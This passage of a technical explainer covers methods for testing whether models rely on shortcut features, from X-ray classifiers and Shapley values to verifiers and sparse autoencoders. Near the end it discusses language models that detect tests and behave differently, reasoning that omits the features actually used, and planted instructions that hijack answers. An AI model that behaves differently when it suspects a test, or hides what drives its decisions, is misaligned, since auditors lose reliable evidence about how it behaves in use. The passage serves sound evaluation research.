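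On film reviews, UNMASK confirmed none of the 13 sentiment patterns it could test, and the average changes were below one point. Ravuru and Srivastava see this as a sign that the method doesn't flag legitimate features. But a rewrite that stays negative must replace "awful" with another criticism, so the prediction might hardly change even if the model relies heavily on such words.

One full run for language inference cost less than $10 in language model fees. UNMASK can find only patterns that someone could write as a line of code, which excludes most differences of topic or style.

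### Varying what the model encodes

It is hard to change a patient's apparent age in an X-ray without also changing signs of disease, because age affects those signs too. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, therefore change the model instead of the image. They train many versions of a classifier that contain different amounts of information about age, and check whether the versions with more are also less fair.

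Each version has an extra output that predicts age. During training, the researchers either strengthened the signal from this output, so that the network encoded age more clearly, or reversed it, so that the network discarded information about age. They trained 125 models, using five random seeds for each of 25 settings. To measure how much information about age each model encoded, they froze it and trained a simple predictor of age on its internal values. The average error was 6.4 years for a network trained only to predict age and 13.6 years for guessing the average age, so the errors of a useful set of models should span most of that range.

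Brown and colleagues measure unfairness by how strongly a model's error rates vary with age. If greater unfairness correlates with more accurate age prediction, they take this as a sign of shortcut learning.

| Task and training data | Age gap between classes | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, biased data | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
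| Effusion, balanced data | About 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |

The results for effusion follow the bias the researchers introduced, which is good evidence that the method works. They also show why it isn't enough to find that a model encodes an attribute. Among models that predicted age about equally well, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age in those trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on biased data.

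The acne classifier encoded age and performed unequally across ages, but Brown and colleagues found no significant sign of a shortcut. They suggest the unequal performance may have other causes, such as acne looking different in older patients. This negative result is less clear than the one from the balanced data, because the correlation is almost as strong as the one they accept as evidence of a shortcut in the original effusion data.

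Shortcut testing evaluates a training procedure rather than one finished model, and it doesn't measure how large the effect is. It also defines a shortcut more narrowly, so a model that relies on age without becoming less fair would pass. A developer could use it to choose how to train a model, then test the trained model with edited images as far as the generator allows.

### Choosing what to test

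An intervention test doesn't require a baseline image or the interpretation of a heatmap, but someone must first think of a feature to test. Attribution can be used to find candidate features to confirm with an edit, as it was with the tag on the horse photographs. Cooke and colleagues instead started with an edit and, after it had changed a prediction, used heatmaps to check whether one of the models was responding to the added disease.

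The source of the suggestions limits what the tests can find. On the toxic comments, Ravuru and Srivastava compared GPT-4o's suggestions with a simpler search for single words that correlate with the label. The search's ten best words were all insults, and none named an identity group. GPT-4o's patterns covered six of the eight groups in the dataset's annotations but missed "male" and "female". *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also uses an AI agent for the search. Its training data consist of 576 X-rays with both a collapsed lung and a chest drain, which treats the condition, and 576 with neither. Because the two always appear together, it takes an edited image, such as one with only the drain erased, to show which of them a model uses. *SHORTKIT-ML* combines several methods for detecting shortcuts in medical images, which could suggest more inputs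 to test.

A tester should confirm each candidate on new images, because a pattern that stood out in one sample may be a coincidence. Testing many candidates also requires more data. To have 95% confidence that the bounds for all 20 candidates hold, for example, a tester can allow each one a 0.25% chance of error instead of 5%. Each candidate then needs about 6,000 pairs without a flip, rather than 3,000, to reach a bound of 0.1%.

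The list should include any feature the model must not use, even if its attribution is zero, since the baseline may have hidden it. The tester should also look for cues that can replace one another. Suppose a model adds 0.4 to its score if an X-ray has a hospital's tag, that hospital's distinctive border, or both. Erasing the tag from an image with both has no effect, so a test that only erases tags could find no flips. Erasing both cues lowers the score by 0.4, as does erasing the tag from an image without the border. Adding and removing cues, both separately and together, makes such reliance much harder to miss.

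## Can it be proved that a model ignores a feature?

If 3,000 intervention tests never change the model's decision, a tester can bound how often the feature matters, but untested inputs or interventions may still change it. A proof covers every input in a stated set, including combinations of cues that nobody thought to test. Researchers in logic-based explainability have worked out what such a proof must show and how software can find one.

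### Sufficient, relevant and necessary features

Take one input v and the model's decision D(v). A set S of features is sufficient if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the decision, whatever the others are:

D(x) = D(v) for every input x with x_S = v_S.

The set of all features is always sufficient, so the informative sets are the minimal ones, which stop being sufficient if any feature is removed. Researchers call these sets abductive explanations, and one decision can have several. A feature is relevant to the decision if it is in at least one of them, necessary if in all, and irrelevant if in none. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, use these definitions to ask, for example, whether a sensitive feature can appear in any explanation of a decision.

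The toy X-ray model's scores were 0.1 with neither opacity nor tag, 0.4 with the tag alone, 0.5 with the opacity alone and 0.9 with both. How the tag affects the diagnosis depends on the score threshold for pneumonia.

| Threshold | Image | Decision | Minimal sufficient sets | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Opacity and tag | Pneumonia | {opacity, tag} | Necessary |
| 0.6 | Neither | No pneumonia | {opacity}, {tag} | Relevant, not necessary |
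| 0.45 | Opacity and tag | Pneumonia | {opacity} | Irrelevant |

With a threshold of 0.45, the decision depends only on the opacity. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values gave the tag an attribution of 0.35 because they explain the score, which the tag raises from 0.5 to 0.9. Both scores are above the threshold, so the decision doesn't change. The tag still affects patients if doctors see the score itself or the hospital uses it to decide whom to treat first.

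A feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can flip the decision. If no such change exists, the other features are sufficient together, so some minimal sufficient set leaves the feature out. An intervention test on a single feature therefore tests for necessity. Relevance also covers cues that can replace each other. If an image has both a hospital's tag and its distinctive border, and either is enough for the diagnosis, both are relevant but neither is necessary.

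A feature is irrelevant to a particular decision, not to the model as a whole. With the threshold at 0.6, if an image has an opacity but no tag, the missing tag alone guarantees a decision of "no pneumonia", so the opacity is irrelevant to that decision. If an image has both features, the opacity is necessary for the diagnosis. To prove that a model's decisions ignore a feature, one has to prove that the feature is irrelevant to every decision, which is equivalent to proving that it is necessary for none.

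### The dispute over Shapley values

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue that Shapley values explain models poorly because they can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. The revised version in *Communications of the ACM*, *Explainability is Not a Game* (2024), uses the example of a hypothetical college with a model that predicts how many extra-curricular activities a student will take up. The model predicts 1 for every honours student. For non-honours students, it predicts 4 for arts students from non-urban homes, 7 for arts students from urban homes, and 0 for the rest.

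For an honours student from an urban home who studies science, honours status alone guarantees a prediction of 1, so home and subject are irrelevant. Yet with a baseline that gives equal weight to all 12 kinds of student, the Shapley values are 0 for honours status, 0.083 for home and −0.5 for subject.

The zero comes from cancellation. The average prediction over all 12 kinds of student is 17/12. Adding honours status first lowers the expected prediction by 5/12, and adding it after the home lowers it by 2/3. Adding it once the subject is known raises it by 1/2, whether or not the home is also known. With the Shapley weights, these changes sum to

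−5/12 · 1/3 − 2/3 · 1/6 + 1/2 · 1/6 + 1/2 · 1/3 = 0.

If the two predictions for arts students were 2 and 3 instead of 4 and 7, honours status would rank first, although nothing would have changed for honours students.

The problem also occurs when the output is yes or no. Marques-Silva and Huang's 2023 example has four binary features, and its output is 1 only if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four are 0, the output is 0, and changing any one of the last three flips it. Feature 1 is irrelevant to this decision but has the largest Shapley value, 0.172, compared with −0.120 for each of the others.

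Among all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features, 61.7% have at least one input for which SHAP ranks an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. Across all the functions, this happens for about 10% of inputs, and an irrelevant feature ranks first for only 0.16%. Most of these functions are arbitrary tables that no training procedure would produce, so these percentages don't measure how often SHAP misleads people in practice.

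The main reply is that Shapley values and sufficient sets are used to answer different questions. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) made this point before the dispute began. Shapley values are meant to divide a total fairly among the features, based partly on how the model behaves on many other inputs. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls them "neighbourhood" explanations and minimal sufficient sets "pointwise" ones. On this view, the −0.5 for science is correct, because knowing that a student studies science rules out the predictions of 4 and 7.

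The critics answer this reply in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), arguing that a score of zero for a crucial feature will mislead people whatever the score is supposed to mean. In *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024), they respond to the objection that the examples are artificial tables by presenting models that have real-valued outputs. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes one such model that is continuous and has a limited slope. One of its two inputs fixes the output at the point being explained, but the Shapley values are 0 for that input and 0.5 for the other.

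A 2025 study quoted by Létoffé and colleagues acknowledges the criticisms of SHAP but defends it by citing its "demonstrated effectiveness" and its contribution to discoveries in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity does not establish rigour, and they want the most significant of those conclusions reassessed.

The critics are right that a Shapley value of zero does not show that a feature is unimportant to a single decision. But calling a feature "irrelevant" to that decision can also mislead, because the feature may still affect other predictions. The student's home, for example, changes the prediction for arts students without honours. For an auditor checking whether the model ever uses the student's home, the Shapley value of 0.083 is therefore a better hint than the label "irrelevant".

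Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping Shapley's formula but setting v(S) to 1 if the set S is sufficient and to 0 otherwise. A feature then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. For the toy image with both features, the opacity and the tag each score ½ at a threshold of 0.6. At 0.45, the opacity scores 1 and the tag scores 0. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) suggests a wider family of measures derived from the Shapley value that could also meet the objection.

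The tool nuSHAP estimates the new scores. Létoffé and colleagues compared its top five features with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no overlap. The averages ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers to 0 on handwritten digits. For complex models, nuSHAP checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs, so a nuSHAP score of zero does not prove that such a model ignores the feature.

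### How software finds a proof

To find one minimal sufficient set, software can try to free the features in turn:

1. Fix every feature at its value in the input.
2. Free one feature, and ask a solver whether any input that matches the fixed features gets a different decision.
3. If the solver proves that there is none, leave the feature free. If it finds one, fix the feature again.
4. Do the same for each remaining feature. Those still fixed at the end form a minimal sufficient set.

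The order in which features are freed can affect the result. For the toy image with neither feature and a threshold of 0.6, freeing the opacity first leaves {tag}, and freeing the tag first leaves {opacity}.

For a model that can be written as a logical formula, a solver receives the formula, one statement for each feature's actual value, and a statement that the decision differs from the actual one. These contradict each other, because the model gives the actual decision on the actual input. The solver then searches for a minimal set of feature statements that still contradicts the formula and the statement about the decision.

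Finding one minimal set that leaves a feature out does not prove the feature irrelevant, because another minimal set may contain it. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) describes algorithms that list all the minimal sets, and others that decide relevance directly. Proving that a feature is not necessary takes only one solver query. For a hospital's tag on an X-ray, the tester lets the pixels in the tag's area take any value and fixes the rest. If the solver finds no input with a different decision, nothing printed in that area would change the decision on that X-ray.

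To cover similar X-rays as well, the tester can let the other pixels vary a little. Suppose the toy model accepts faint opacities and partial tags, so that a and b can take any value from 0 to 1. Consider the region where a is at least 0.9 and b has any value. The score rises with both features, so its lowest value in the region is 0.46, at a = 0.9 and b = 0. With the threshold at 0.45, the diagnosis is therefore pneumonia throughout the region, whatever the tag. The proof does not extend to a = 0.8, where a full tag raises the score from 0.42 to 0.8 and so changes the diagnosis.

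This method fails if changing the opacity alone flips the decision somewhere in the region, even if changing the tag never does. The tester then needs to prove that two copies of the model always make the same decision when their input images differ only in the tag.

Neural networks need more elaborate software, called verifiers. Exact verifiers can consider two cases for each ReLU unit: it passes its input on or it outputs zero. A network with 100 ReLU units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of cases. Other verifiers calculate upper and lower bounds on the output, which is much faster. The true output always lies within the bounds, but they may be too wide to settle the question. A failed proof is therefore not evidence that the model relies on the feature, unless the verifier finds an input for which changing the feature changes the decision.

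*VeriX* (2022) uses a verifier to explain image classifiers. It frees pixels in a chosen order, letting each one change by up to a set amount ε. Its successor, VeriX+, can test pixels in batches. The order affects the running time and how many pixels end up in the explanation. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues point out in *FAME* (2026) that choosing a good order is circular, because it requires already knowing which pixels matter.

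Boumazouza and colleagues avoid the fixed order by using the bounds themselves. For each rival class i, the verifier gives a bound on how far its score could exceed that of the chosen class when the pixels in a set A are free:

bᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼ, summed over the pixels j in A.

Here bᵢ is the bound with every pixel fixed, and cᵢⱼ is the most that freeing pixel j could add. If the total is at most zero for every rival, the software can free the whole set at once. Suppose two rivals trail by 10 and 20 points. Freeing pixel 1 could add 2 points for the first rival and 8 for the second, pixel 2 could add 7 and 4, and pixel 3 could add 3 and 3. The software can free pixels 1 and 3 together, because they add at most 5 points for the first rival and 11 for the second. Freeing pixel 2 as well could add 12 points for the first rival, which trails by only 10, so the software keeps pixel 2 fixed, although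 freeing it alone would have been safe.

Testing pixels one at a time and then freeing all those that pass would therefore be a mistake. For example, either the tag or the border can change alone without affecting the decision, but changing both flips it.

### How large a model can be

The difficulty of proving this depends on the type of model. A decision tree ignores any feature that none of its branches test, and fast algorithms exist for finding a minimal sufficient set in a tree. For random forests and neural networks, finding even one such set is computationally hard. Deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for some very simple classifiers, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. *Shapley Revisited* concludes that no importance measure that respects relevance can be easy to compute for these classifiers either. *Logic-Based Explainability*, however, argues that solvers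 have improved so much that problems that are hard in the worst case may still be manageable in practice.

Published run times are for small networks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes a method that starts with a simplified version of the network and adds detail where the proof needs it. The method took 41% less computing time than the standard one-by-one method on handwritten digits, 36% less on small photographs of objects and 56% less on traffic signs.

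Boumazouza and colleagues compared their method with VeriX+ on a computer with an Apple M2 Pro chip. The table shows the average number of features left fixed and the time per image.

| Network | VeriX+ | Boumazouza and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 14 s | 225 in 9 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 57 s | 122 in 6 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 in 56 s | 333 in 5 s |
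| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 in 185 s | 322 in 7 s |

The new method was faster every time and left fewer features fixed on three of the four networks, although it does not guarantee that its sets are minimal. The first network has only two hidden layers of ten units each and classifies 94% of digits correctly. The traffic-sign networks distinguish ten kinds of sign and are 86% and 90% accurate.

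The largest network tested, ResNet-2B, has five convolutional layers and classifies photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on this network. A single round of the new method freed fewer than 6 of the 1,024 pixels on average. Repeating the procedure with tighter bounds freed 476, but took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor. The reported average for the full procedure over the whole dataset was 241 pixels. An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image models, has 49 times as many pixels, and the networks that read such images are usually much deeper.

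### What the proofs cover

In these experiments, a "free" pixel could change by at most 5% of the brightness range for digits, 1% for traffic signs and 2 levels out of 255 for ResNet-2B. Erasing a white tag from a dark film changes the tag's pixels by almost the full range, so a proof with these limits would not cover that change. A tester can allow the full range for the tag's pixels and keep the rest fixed, but the verifier's bounds get looser as the range grows, so it may be unable to prove anything.

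Each proof also applies only to one image and the region around it, so a tester still needs a random sample to draw conclusions about future patients. If the verifier proves for each of 3,000 independently sampled X-rays that no change to the tag's area can alter the decision, the tester can be 95% confident that the same holds for at least 99.9% of X-rays from that source. This is stronger evidence than editing the tag in 3,000 X-rays, because each proof covers everything that could appear in the area instead of one or two versions of the tag.

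Pixels also correspond poorly to the features that matter to a hospital. The tag may appear somewhere else on the next film, and blur and scanner contrast aren't confined to one area whose pixels a proof could let vary. Zech and colleagues could identify the source from most regions of an NIH image, so even a proof that a model ignores the corner of an X-ray would not show that it ignores which hospital the X-ray came from. In a table, each feature has its own column, so a proof comes closer to what a safety engineer wants to claim, though another column may still carry the same information.

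The usual definitions also count impossible inputs, such as a child with a 1950 date of birth. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that ignoring the constraints between features can greatly increase the number of redundant explanations, and proposes definitions that count only possible inputs. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) suggests instead marking impossible inputs as "don't care", so that the decision on them doesn't affect the explanation.

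Excluding impossible inputs can change the verdict on a feature, even though the model stays the same. With a threshold of 0.6, the tag was necessary on the toy image with both features. If a tester assumes that tags and opacities always occur together, either one is enough to guarantee the diagnosis, and the tag is no longer necessary. This verdict is only as reliable as the assumption. If a clinic sends in an X-ray with an opacity and no tag, the missing tag changes the diagnosis. A proof that covers all inputs, including impossible ones, does not depend on such an assumption, but it is harder to obtain because a single impossible input on which the feature matters rules it out.

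## How is reliance checked in large language models?

The checks described so far start from a list of inputs, such as the columns of a table or the pixels of an image. A large language model takes free text as input, which has no such list. Users can ask the same question in many ways, and a prompt may include a long conversation, several documents and the results of a web search. The model's answer may also depend on what it learned in training instead of on any of this material.

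The output is harder to compare too. A language model usually generates its answer with some randomness, so two runs on the same prompt can give different answers. If a tester edits the prompt and the answer changes, the edit may not be the cause. The tester can generate many answers to each version of the prompt and compare, for example, how often they recommend surgery. The tester can also take one answer and calculate how the edit changes the model's probability of writing it.

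A safety tester often needs to check for reliance on a concept, not on particular words. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to judge from referral letters how urgent each case is, for a condition where the patient's sex is irrelevant. A letter can reveal the patient's sex through a first name, a pronoun or a mention of a husband, and deleting one of these leaves the others. The tester can instead rewrite the whole letter, as Ravuru and Srivastava did to test text classifiers for shortcuts, or look for the concept inside the model.

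### Attribution to passages of the context

A simpler check is to trace a statement in the model's answer back to the passages that led to it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this for sentences in the context, meaning the documents supplied with the question. It distinguishes sources that cause a statement from sources that support it. Suppose a model misreads "the patient's mother had diabetes" and writes that the patient has diabetes. Nothing in the context supports this statement, but the sentence about the mother caused it. The citations that chatbots add to their answers are usually meant to show support, so they are not evidence of reliance.

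Their method, also called ContextCite, works as follows:

1. Split the context into sentences and choose a statement from the model's answer.
2. Make shortened versions of the context by deleting random sets of sentences. Write vᵢ = 1 if sentence i stays and vᵢ = 0 if it goes.
3. For each version v, calculate f(v), the probability that the model would write the original statement.
4. Fit a linear model, log[f(v)/(1 − f(v))] ≈ b + Σ wᵢvᵢ. The weight wᵢ is the attribution of sentence i.

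ContextCite is close to LIME with sentences as the features. A statement typically depends on only a few sentences, so ContextCite fits the weights with the lasso, which sets most of them to zero. It therefore needs few runs. In one example, 32 shortened versions of a 98-sentence context were enough.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the attributions by deleting the highest-scoring sentences and measuring the drop in the statement's log-probability. If the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.06, for instance, the drop is about 2.3. They used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets and two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 shortened versions, ContextCite matched or beat deleting sentences one at a time and scores based on gradients, similarity of meaning or attention weights. Attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others, did almost as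 well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

When instructions planted in the context took over the model's answer, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. This is a favourable test, because text that takes over an answer has an unusually large effect.

Random deletion also helps when sentences repeat each other. Suppose two sentences mention the same allergy, and either is enough for the model to report it. Deleting them one at a time has no effect, so both score zero. Random deletion sometimes removes both, and a linear fit without the lasso gives each sentence half of the joint effect. Together, the two weights correctly predict the effect of removing both sentences, but each overstates the effect of removing only one.

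ContextCite has two limitations as a check on reliance. It measures the probability of the original wording, which can fall because the model would now word the same advice differently. It also doesn't show which part of a sentence the model used. For example, deleting "Mrs Jones, 54, has chest pain" removes the patient's sex, age and symptom together.

### Finding concepts inside the model

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. One explanation is that the model represents more concepts than the list has numbers, using a different direction for each concept, and that these directions overlap.

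A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to find these directions. It splits an activation x into

x = Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x),

where each direction vᵢ is an internal feature, fᵢ(x) is its strength, b is a constant and ε(x) is the part that the autoencoder fails to capture. Training rewards a small error and a small number of active features. It does not require the features to make sense to people. Someone, or another language model, has to name them afterwards by reading the texts that activate them most. A name can pass the usual tests because it describes something that merely correlates with what the feature does, as Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, note.

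An active feature shows at most that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers ablate the feature, which means setting its strength to zero and letting the model continue. If m is a measure of the output, such as the log-probability of a diagnosis, the effect is

m(x with fᵢ = 0) − m(x).

Running the model separately for every feature would take too long, so Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use gradients to estimate each feature's effect on the output. They then inspect only the features with large estimated effects. Researchers can also steer the model by strengthening a feature, then check whether the output changes as they would expect from the feature's name.

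An attribution graph shows how a model's internal features contribute to each other and to the answer. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed a "Texas" feature activating before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This swap is stronger evidence than the graph, because it would probably have failed if the graph had been wrong.

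The graph describes a replacement model, a more readable network that researchers train to imitate the original. In *CLT-Forge* (2026), replacement models for two small language models captured about 70–80% of the variance they were meant to reproduce. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image generator, warns that a graph can be internally consistent and still wrongly predict the original model's behavior. It therefore tests its graphs by ablating features in the original model.

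Ablating almost any group of features may disturb the output, so the test also needs a control. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses as its control a random group of features of the same size, spread over the layers in the same way but unrelated to the concept. If ablating the "patient's sex" features changes the urgency rating no more than ablating the random group does, the test has not shown that the model relies on sex.

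### Removing gender from a classifier of professions

Marks and colleagues used internal features to find and remove a shortcut. They called their method SHIFT, short for "spurious human-interpretable feature trimming". They trained a classifier on the internal activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

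They then proceeded as follows:

1. Estimate which internal features affect the classifier's accuracy on the training data. This gave 67 features.
2. Inspect each one by reading the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more or less likely. The researchers judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession. One, for example, promoted words associated with women.
3. Ablate those 55 features.
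4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same biased data, with the features still ablated.

In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender instead of their profession, so 50% is ideal. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
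| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT almost eliminated the reliance on gender without any training examples of male nurses or female professors. The further training did not bring that reliance back, even though gender still predicted every label. Marks and colleagues could not do the same with individual neurons, because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced data to choose 55 neurons to remove, worst-group accuracy reached only 41.5%.

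Much simpler methods work just as well on this task. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* describes a classifier trained on the biased biographies with pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" deleted. Its accuracy was 93.7% overall and 89.2% on its worst group. Ten of the 55 features that SHIFT ablated came from the very start of the network, where the model has done little more than look up each word. Ablating only those ten gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, compared with 58.5% for ablating only the other 45. The paper concludes that the task is too easy to show whether SHIFT is useful, not that SHIFT is a bad method.

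Deleting gendered words requires knowing that gender is the problem, whereas a list of influential features might reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. The experiment does not test this advantage, because the researchers who judged the features had chosen gender as the shortcut themselves. A better test would use a shortcut that no short list of words can capture, and reviewers who do not know the shortcut.

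### Comparisons with simple baselines

Since 2025, several groups have compared sparse autoencoders with cheaper methods. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma models. One task was to detect whether a text contains a concept. The other was to steer the model towards the concept while keeping its answer fluent and relevant, which a language model graded from 0 to 2. These are some of the average results:

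| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |

The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations. Both need labelled examples. They detected concepts much better than the autoencoders did, even though the list of concepts came from the autoencoders' feature names. Poor names explain much of the gap. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature, its AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which is about the same as the AUC from counting words.

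The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. A direction that reveals whether a concept is present may therefore have little influence on what the model writes, so finding one does not by itself show that the model relies on that concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly defend autoencoders. They named features by matching them to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts. With these names, steering worked almost as well as LoRA, a common form of lightweight fine-tuning, which had scored 0.615 in the original comparison. Prompting still worked better, but it is a demanding baseline because developers train these models to follow instructions. A reliance check also needs to show only that a feature affects the output, not that steering with the feature is the best way to control the output.

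Autoencoders also add little to ordinary classifiers. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they simulated choosing the method that did best on validation data, either from five ordinary methods alone or from those plus classifiers built on autoencoder features. The autoencoder classifiers won on 14 tasks, but including them as an option slightly lowered average performance on the test data. Nor did they help consistently when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. They exposed spurious correlations in some datasets, but Kantamneni and colleagues could also find these with simple methods.

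More basically, autoencoders may not find the concepts a model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variance in these activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the features they found were common ones.

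On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that had one part fixed at, or kept close to, random values. The restricted versions scored about as well as the fully trained ones on how interpretable their features were (0.87 against 0.90) and on how precisely researchers could edit the model with them (0.73 against 0.72). Good scores on these benchmarks therefore don't show that an autoencoder has found the concepts the model uses.

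These results affect claims that a model uses an input differently from claims that it doesn't. If ablating a feature changes the output much more than ablating a matched random group does, the model relies on that direction, regardless of how the autoencoder found it. What the direction represents is less certain. But failing to find a feature for a hospital's name is very weak evidence that a model ignores the hospital, because a rare concept may have no feature of its own or may be in the error term ε(x). Changing the hospital's name in the prompt is a better test and takes less work.

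Newer tools called natural language autoencoders describe an activation in English. One copy of the model writes the description, and another reconstructs the activation from it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and for three Claude models the reconstructions captured about 60–80% of the variance in the activations. Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining what it does.

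Such descriptions can still give researchers useful leads. In one case that Šekrst and Geld recount, descriptions from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the model was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt indicated this. The descriptions helped the researchers find evidence of a problem in the training data, where faulty examples paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

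### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning is itself an output and can be plausible without being faithful. It may leave out the feature that decided the answer or include one that made no difference. For example, a model may write that it rated a case as urgent because of chest pain when it did not rely on the chest pain. Šekrst and Geld compare this to findings in psychology that people's accounts of their own behaviour can differ from its real causes.

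Training could make such omissions more frequent. Suppose a developer penalises the hospital's model whenever its reasoning mentions the patient's sex. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer using the patient's sex or by no longer mentioning it, and someone who reads only the reasoning can't tell which has happened. A penalty on attribution maps carries the same risk.

If a model's reasoning doesn't mention a feature, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model didn't use it, but a tester can measure how often the reasoning leaves out a particular feature. For the hospital's model, the tester could add a senior doctor's guess about the diagnosis to half of the letters, find the cases where the guess changes the urgency rating, and count how many of the written explanations mention it. If 60 out of 100 do, someone reading the explanations would miss 40% of the cases in which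 the guess mattered. The count applies only to that feature and that version of the model. Reasoning is most useful as a source of features to test, because a tester can check any feature it mentions by editing the prompt.

### Signs of being tested

A test may differ from real use in ways that a model can detect. For example, a fictional patient may have an implausible name, the task may resemble a published benchmark, or the situation may offer an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave. These differences should not affect the model's behavior. If they do, the model relies on an unintended feature that is common in tests but rare in real use, and its test results do not carry over to real use.

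The problem resembles a hospital's tag that appears on every test image, except that the testers add the tag themselves. Let s be the share of tests in which the model detects such signs. If its failure rate is q₁ with the signs and q₀ without them, the tests measure

s · q₁ + (1 − s) · q₀,

but safety in real use depends on q₀.

Suppose, as a worst case, that a model detects the signs in 90% of 3,000 tests and never fails when it does. Only the other 300 or so tests provide information about q₀, the failure rate when the model does not detect the signs. If there are no failures in those tests, the 95% upper bound on q₀ is about 1%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 informative tests would give. More tests of the same kind would lower the bound slowly, or not at all if the model detected the signs in every test.

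*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents as purposes of oversight. A model's reliance on signs that it is being tested is most damaging to audits before deployment, because auditors have to predict the model's behaviour in use from its behaviour in tests.

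The most direct check is to give the model the same task with and without signs that it is being tested, and compare its behaviour. Testers can remove obvious signs by making the prompts more realistic or basing them on real conversations, but they may miss signs that the model can detect. They can also try to change the model's internal representation of being tested. According to Šekrst and Geld, Anthropic's researchers evaluated natural language autoencoders by editing prompts to make them more realistic and by steering the model towards and away from awareness of being tested. Each change moved the autoencoder's measure of that awareness in the expected direction.

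These results show that something inside the model tracks the difference between tests and use. Šekrst and Geld point out that it need not be a belief about being tested, because a representation of artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. Reliance on either would make a model behave differently in use, so the distinction matters less for deciding whether test results carry over than for fixing the tests, since a formatting cue is easier to remove.

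Šekrst and Geld describe measurements of the autoencoder's readout, not of how often the model misbehaved. To measure reliance, a tester would suppress the model's representation of being tested, repeat the safety tests and compare the failure rates, using suppression of a matched random group of features as a control. If failures rise well above the control, the earlier results depended partly on the model detecting the test. If they don't, the suppression may have been incomplete, so the tester should also measure whether the model still distinguishes tests from real use.

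## How does evidence about reliance enter a safety case?

To use a measurement such as a flip rate or a ranking of features in a safety case, someone has to state which claim it supports and argue that it does. Jia and colleagues do this for the model mentioned earlier that predicts when a patient can come off a ventilator, in enough detail for a reader to follow the argument from measurement to claim.

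### The ventilator case

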